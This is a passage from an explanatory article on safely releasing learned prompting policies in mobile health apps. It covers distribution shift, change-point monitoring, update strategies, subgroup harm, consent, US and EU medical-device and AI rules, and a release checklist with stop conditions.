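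In one example, the outcome without treatment differs between two environments, but treatment always adds 1 + x to it, where x is a variable the software observes. Treatment therefore helps whenever x is above −1, and a policy that treats only in those cases works in both environments. In a sample from this example, a test correctly rejected the hypothesis that outcomes followed the same pattern in both environments (p = 0.01), but did not reject the hypothesis that treatment effects did (p = 0.64).

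In a partly simulated case study built from HeartSteps data, a policy that used only effect-invariant variables did better in new environments than one that used all the available information. This suggests leaving out variables whose link to the effect of prompts changes between environments, even if they improve predictions in the trial.

The test needs a lot of data, though. Suppose a prompt raises Nadia's step count by 0.10 on the log scale in one city and does nothing in another. With the noise assumed for her earlier, a test would need about 26,000 decision points in each city, or 58 people with 450 decision points each, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Finding no significant difference in a smaller trial is therefore only weak evidence that the policy will transfer.

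### What changes between ADAPT's two trials

ADAPT avoids the most obvious shift because its 12-week and 36-week trials both enrol cardiac rehabilitation patients. But Liu and colleagues had to use substitutes for several measures that the earlier trial did not collect.

| Measure in the 36-week trial | Substitute from the 12-week trial |
|---|---|
| Active minutes before and after each decision | Step counts over the same periods |
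| A morning check-in about expected feelings and the previous day's activity | A survey at the end of the previous day |
| A rating of "being active", from unenjoyable to enjoyable | A rating of how "exercise" feels, from very terrible to wonderful |

The substitutes are reasonable but inexact. A slow shopping trip can add 2,000 steps but few active minutes, while a session on an exercise bike adds many active minutes but few steps. Someone who enjoys gardening may rate "being active" highly and "exercise" poorly.

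Changing the survey time could also distort the estimate of how useful participants find the app. The estimate weights the share of daily check-ins completed by 0.905. Suppose people complete 60 percent of evening surveys but 80 percent of morning ones because mornings are more convenient. The estimate would rise by 0.905 × 0.2 = 0.18 at first, although nobody found the app more useful. The formula stays fixed for the whole trial, so the error would remain.

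The team could check the substitutes early in the new trial. Fitbits record steps as well as active minutes, and a random subset of participants could answer both versions of the questions for a few weeks.

### When a signal weakens

In the earlier example, Nadia opened the app in the morning with probability 0.7 if she was receptive and 0.3 if she was worn out. When she didn't open it, the estimated probability that she was receptive fell from 0.6 to 0.39, so the policy sent nothing.

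Suppose the released app adds a food diary, which Nadia also opens when she is worn out, and a home-screen display, which often means she doesn't need to open the app when she is receptive. The probabilities are now 0.55 and 0.45.

1. She is receptive and leaves the app closed with probability 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27.
2. She is worn out and leaves it closed with probability 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22.
3. The correct belief after a closed app is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.22) = 0.55.
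4. A prompt is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so the software should send it.

The old policy still calculates 0.39 and sends no prompt. It now earns about 0.15 per decision, which is half what it earned before and less than the 0.20 it would earn by ignoring the signal and always sending. But the share of mornings on which it sends a prompt has only fallen from 54 to 51 percent, so a monitor of prompt rates would probably miss the fault.

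The clearest evidence would come from prompts sent on mornings when the app was closed. Their average value has risen from −0.22 to 0.10, and about 74 such prompts would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. A policy that never sends prompts on those mornings can't collect this evidence. If the policy sends them with the minimum probability of 0.1, data from 100 users would be enough in about 15 days, but Nadia alone would need four years. Real step counts are much noisier than the rewards in this example, so a real app would need more data.

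### Tests that could detect a shift

Before release, designers can compare the trial's participants with the intended users. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* recommends checking baseline variables likely to predict the outcome or the effect of a prompt. If many variables could matter, Gazi and colleagues recommend condensing them into a few summary measures and testing those for differences. These comparisons cannot detect a change in how people respond to prompts.

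After release, a change-point test can check whether the best action has changed. In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) estimate each action's long-run value before and after many possible dates. If the largest difference exceeds what chance would produce, they conclude that the best policy may have changed. The method can detect both sudden and gradual changes. It also finds the most recent stable period, so that an algorithm can learn from that period alone.

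The team applied it to data from the 2018 Intern Health Study, the trial with medical interns mentioned earlier. In some medical specialties, allowing for change raised the estimated benefit of the learned policy by about 100 steps a day. The estimate comes from old data, and nobody has tested the resulting policy on new interns.

Regular testing also produces false alarms. An app that runs an independent test every week with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Designers should use a stricter threshold for automatic action and have weaker signals trigger a review. They should also test known subgroups separately, since a change that affects a tenth of users may hardly move the average.

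### Freeze, keep learning or relearn in stages

**Freezing the policy** lets reviewers inspect the exact rule every user will get and prevents bad data from changing it. But the policy may become outdated, as in Nadia's example. It may also be less tested than it seems. PEARL tested a policy that changed every week, so no group received the final version for the whole trial. In most of HeartSteps, each user had a personal policy, so there is no single final version to freeze. A frozen policy needs its own trial or a cautious release, regular tests for shift, and an expiry date after which it cannot run without a new review. It should also keep sending some prompts at random, or the tests will lack data.

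**Continuing to learn** lets the policy adapt to each user and to new conditions, but it is difficult to decide how quickly to forget old data. If an algorithm weights all data equally, ten weeks of new behaviour after a year of use make up only 16 percent of its data. If the weight of old data halves every 30 days, the algorithm adapts faster, but with two decision points a day it learns from the equivalent of only 87 decision points. Under the assumptions used for Nadia, that much data reduces the variance of her starting estimate by just 17 percent.

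Gazi and colleagues warn that when a learning algorithm's model is too simple for the real situation, its probabilities may never settle, and repeated runs in the same environment can end with different policies. A good result from one launch therefore does not guarantee the same result from another. Continual learning needs automatic checks on every update, limits on how far probabilities can move, a saved version to restore and a comparison group that keeps an earlier policy.

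**Relearning in stages** keeps the policy fixed for a few months while the software collects data, then replaces it after a review. Rim recommends something similar, with cautious offline updates to prevent sudden, untested changes during treatment. The app may run an outdated policy between reviews, and a rushed review can approve a bad update for everyone at once. A sensible cycle would be:

1. Fit a candidate policy to recent data, including data from people who left.
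2. Compare it with the current policy using held-out users and several simulators.
3. Run it silently, so that the software records its choices but does not act on them.
4. Randomly assign a small share of users to the candidate and the rest to the current policy.
5. Expand the release only if benefits and harms meet limits set in advance.

Step 4 needs more users than many apps have. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in monthly opt-outs from 10 to 12 percent requires about 3,800 users in each group. For a rise from 10 to 15 percent, it requires about 680. The team behind a small app can detect only large harms this way, so it should change the policy less often and ask users directly about burden.

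Relearning in stages is the best default for most prompting apps. Walking habits and phones usually change over months, so nightly updates offer little extra protection against those changes. They also make review much harder. Personal learning within tight limits may be worthwhile if a trial has shown that it helps. No trial has compared the three approaches after release, so this recommendation is based on reasoning and simulation.

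### When pooled learning serves a minority badly

Liao and colleagues suggest that pooling everyone's data could particularly help people who join late, provided users are similar enough.

Suppose an evening prompt raises step counts by 0.2 on the log scale for 90 percent of users. The other 10 percent work nights, and the prompt lowers their counts by 0.4 because it interrupts their sleep. The average effect is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.14, so a fully pooled policy learns to prompt everyone. More data make the estimate of this average more precise, and the overall reward looks good. If the state does not include work schedules, the policy cannot distinguish the two groups.

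MiWaves used a compromise in which each user starts near the group average and their own data gets more weight over time. With the starting uncertainty and noise assumed for Nadia, a night worker's estimate would fall below zero after about 146 decision points, or ten weeks at two a day. That is better than never, but many people would have muted the app by then.

Learning can also make unequal treatment worse. The Evidence Ladder warns that giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit that the data show for that group, which then seems to justify giving it even less. In a prompting app, a group that gets few prompts also supplies little evidence that prompts would help.

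*Counterfactual inference in sequential experiments* (2022) describes a small HeartSteps trial of pooling, in which 10 of the 45 users shared one algorithm and the other 35 each had their own. A minority of one in ten would be a single person in the pooled group, so the trial could not show whether pooling harms minorities. That harm has been predicted but not documented in these apps.

Designers can reduce harm to particular groups by recording the circumstances that matter, such as usual sleeping hours, and letting users set them directly. They should report effects, opt-outs and complaints for each important group, with confidence intervals. The interval for a group that makes up a tenth of users is about three times as wide as the interval for the whole sample, so a finding of "no significant harm" may only mean that the group was too small for harm to be detected.

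### Reviewing the evidence before release

The Evidence Ladder, a 2026 review by Zhao, organizes the evidence for a health policy into six rungs. Strong evidence on a higher rung does not replace evidence on the lower rungs. ADAPT shows how a team might use the ladder.

| Rung | Question for a prompting app | ADAPT's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the reward and actions reflect what users need? | A causal diagram from experts and a reward based on feelings about activity |
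| Identification | Can the earlier data show what prompts do? | Randomized suggestions, but with substituted measures and 28 people |
| Estimation | Is the new policy likely to do better? | One of five algorithms beat random sending in simulation |
| Stress testing | Does it still work if conditions change? | Three simulators with weaker or stronger effects |
| Prospective study | Does it help real people? | The 36-week trial, planned to start in fall 2026 |
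| Lifecycle | Does it keep working after release? | None yet |

Zhao also proposes an evidence card that lists the highest rung of the ladder a policy has reached, the people and setting involved, the policies the team rejected, and the conditions that would make the chosen policy unacceptable. The card would stop a company from presenting a simulation as proof that its app improves health. The ladder is only a proposal, and nobody has shown that teams who use it release safer policies.

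Its advice to run a policy silently before use needs care here. A silent run can reveal missing data, strange probabilities or far too many intended prompts, but it cannot show how much the policy burdens users, because they receive nothing.

### Ethics review and consent

Trial participants' consent does not cover people who use the app later. Participants agree to random prompts for a fixed period, but someone who simply downloads the app may assume that every prompt is meant to help them.

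The app should explain in plain words that it sends some prompts at random, that its rule for timing them may change, whose data it learns from, and whether anyone reads survey answers. Users should be able to refuse experimentation and use a simple fixed schedule instead. Consent hidden in long terms of service would not properly inform users or give them that choice.

Ethics review may not be required. The main US rules for research on people apply mostly to federally funded studies, and they define research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that randomizes prompts only to improve its own product may fall outside them. An independent review is still sensible when an app asks about mood or drug use, enrols teenagers or patients, or plans to publish its results. The reviewers should also see major changes made after release, because approval of the original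 policy is little evidence that a later version is acceptable.

### When medical device and AI rules apply

In both the United States and the European Union, whether an app is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. Using a learning algorithm does not by itself make it one.

US law excludes software from its definition of a medical device if the software only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. Under guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not intend to check whether low-risk general wellness products meet device requirements. This includes some products whose makers say that healthy habits may reduce the risk or impact of a chronic disease, if that link is well accepted. A separate FDA policy takes a similar approach to low-risk apps that coach people with heart disease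 to exercise or send motivational messages to people recovering from addiction.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software with a medical purpose, such as treating or preventing disease, but not software for lifestyle and wellbeing. Software that informs decisions about treatment or diagnosis is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it. Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device and needs such an assessment counts as high-risk. Freezing the policy does not avoid this classification, because the Act's definition of AI does not require a system to keep learning.

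| Type of app | Likely position in the US | Likely position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Walking prompts for the general public, with no claims about disease | Wellness product | Not a medical device |
| Activity coaching for heart patients | Possibly a low-risk device for which the FDA does not enforce the rules | A device if the maker claims that it treats or prevents disease |
| Prompts that the maker says treat depression | Medical device | Medical device, probably class IIa or higher, and high-risk AI |

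When the algorithm in a regulated device updates itself, the regulator has reviewed only an earlier version. In the US, manufacturers can address this with a **predetermined change control plan**. Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, the plan should contain a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can cover automatic updates and updates that differ between patients. Changes outside it may need a new review if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

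A plan for a prompting app might let the software re-estimate the effects of prompts within fixed probability limits, but not add a new reward or start prompting a new group of patients. Relearning in stages fits this system well because each update can pass the same tests before release. Nightly learning could also fit, but the maker would have to show that automatic tests can catch a bad update.

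Similarly, under the AI Act, future changes that the maker of a high-risk system describes in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications that require a new assessment. Makers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning, as when a group gets fewer and fewer prompts. Device rules apply separately, so a change may still need approval.

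The AI Act's requirements for medical devices were originally due to apply in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028, and the next month it proposed changing the device rules themselves. A team should therefore check the law in force shortly before release.

The largest gap in oversight is for wellness apps. A walking app can change its policy every night for millions of people without any device regulator reviewing the algorithm. General consumer and privacy laws still apply, but it is mostly up to the company to check for burden, shift and subgroup harm.

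### Release checklist

A named person who does not report to the team that built the policy should sign each item.

| Before release | Ready when |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The team has written down the intended users, health claims, reward and known gaps in the reward |
| Evidence | A randomized trial supports the policy, and the evidence card states what remains untested |
| Differences from the trial | The team has compared users, devices, support, season and length of use, and has tested substituted measures |
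| Fixed limits | Caps, quiet hours, driving blocks and the off switch work on real phones, including during a server failure |
| Crisis answers | Trained staff can respond on time, or the app does not ask the questions |
| Burden | The software records opt-outs, muting, complaints and unanswered surveys |
| Subgroups | Reports cover the groups most likely to respond differently, with intervals |
| Updates | The team has chosen to freeze, continue learning or relearn in stages, and can restore an earlier version |
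| Comparison | A random share of users stays on an earlier or simpler policy |
| Consent and law | Users can understand and refuse experimentation, and a specialist has checked the current rules |

Before it sees any results, the team should also agree on conditions for stopping. The numbers below are examples for an app with thousands of users, and a riskier app needs stricter ones.

| Condition | Immediate action |
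|---|---|
| The app sends a prompt to someone who is driving | Stop all prompts that depend on the driving sensor |
| Staff miss a crisis answer or respond late | Contact the user, pause new enrolment and review every recent answer |
| Any user exceeds the cap or gets prompts after switching them off | Stop prompts for everyone affected until the fault is fixed |
| Monthly opt-outs or muting are at least 2 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, and the interval excludes zero | Restore the earlier policy |
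| The estimated effect in any important group is negative, and the interval excludes zero | Stop the learned policy for that group and review it for everyone |
| An update fails a test or moves probabilities beyond the agreed limit | Keep the last approved version |
| A device, survey or app feature that supplies the state changes | Stop learning from the new data until the team has checked them |
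| The policy reaches its expiry date without a review | Switch to a simple schedule with few prompts |
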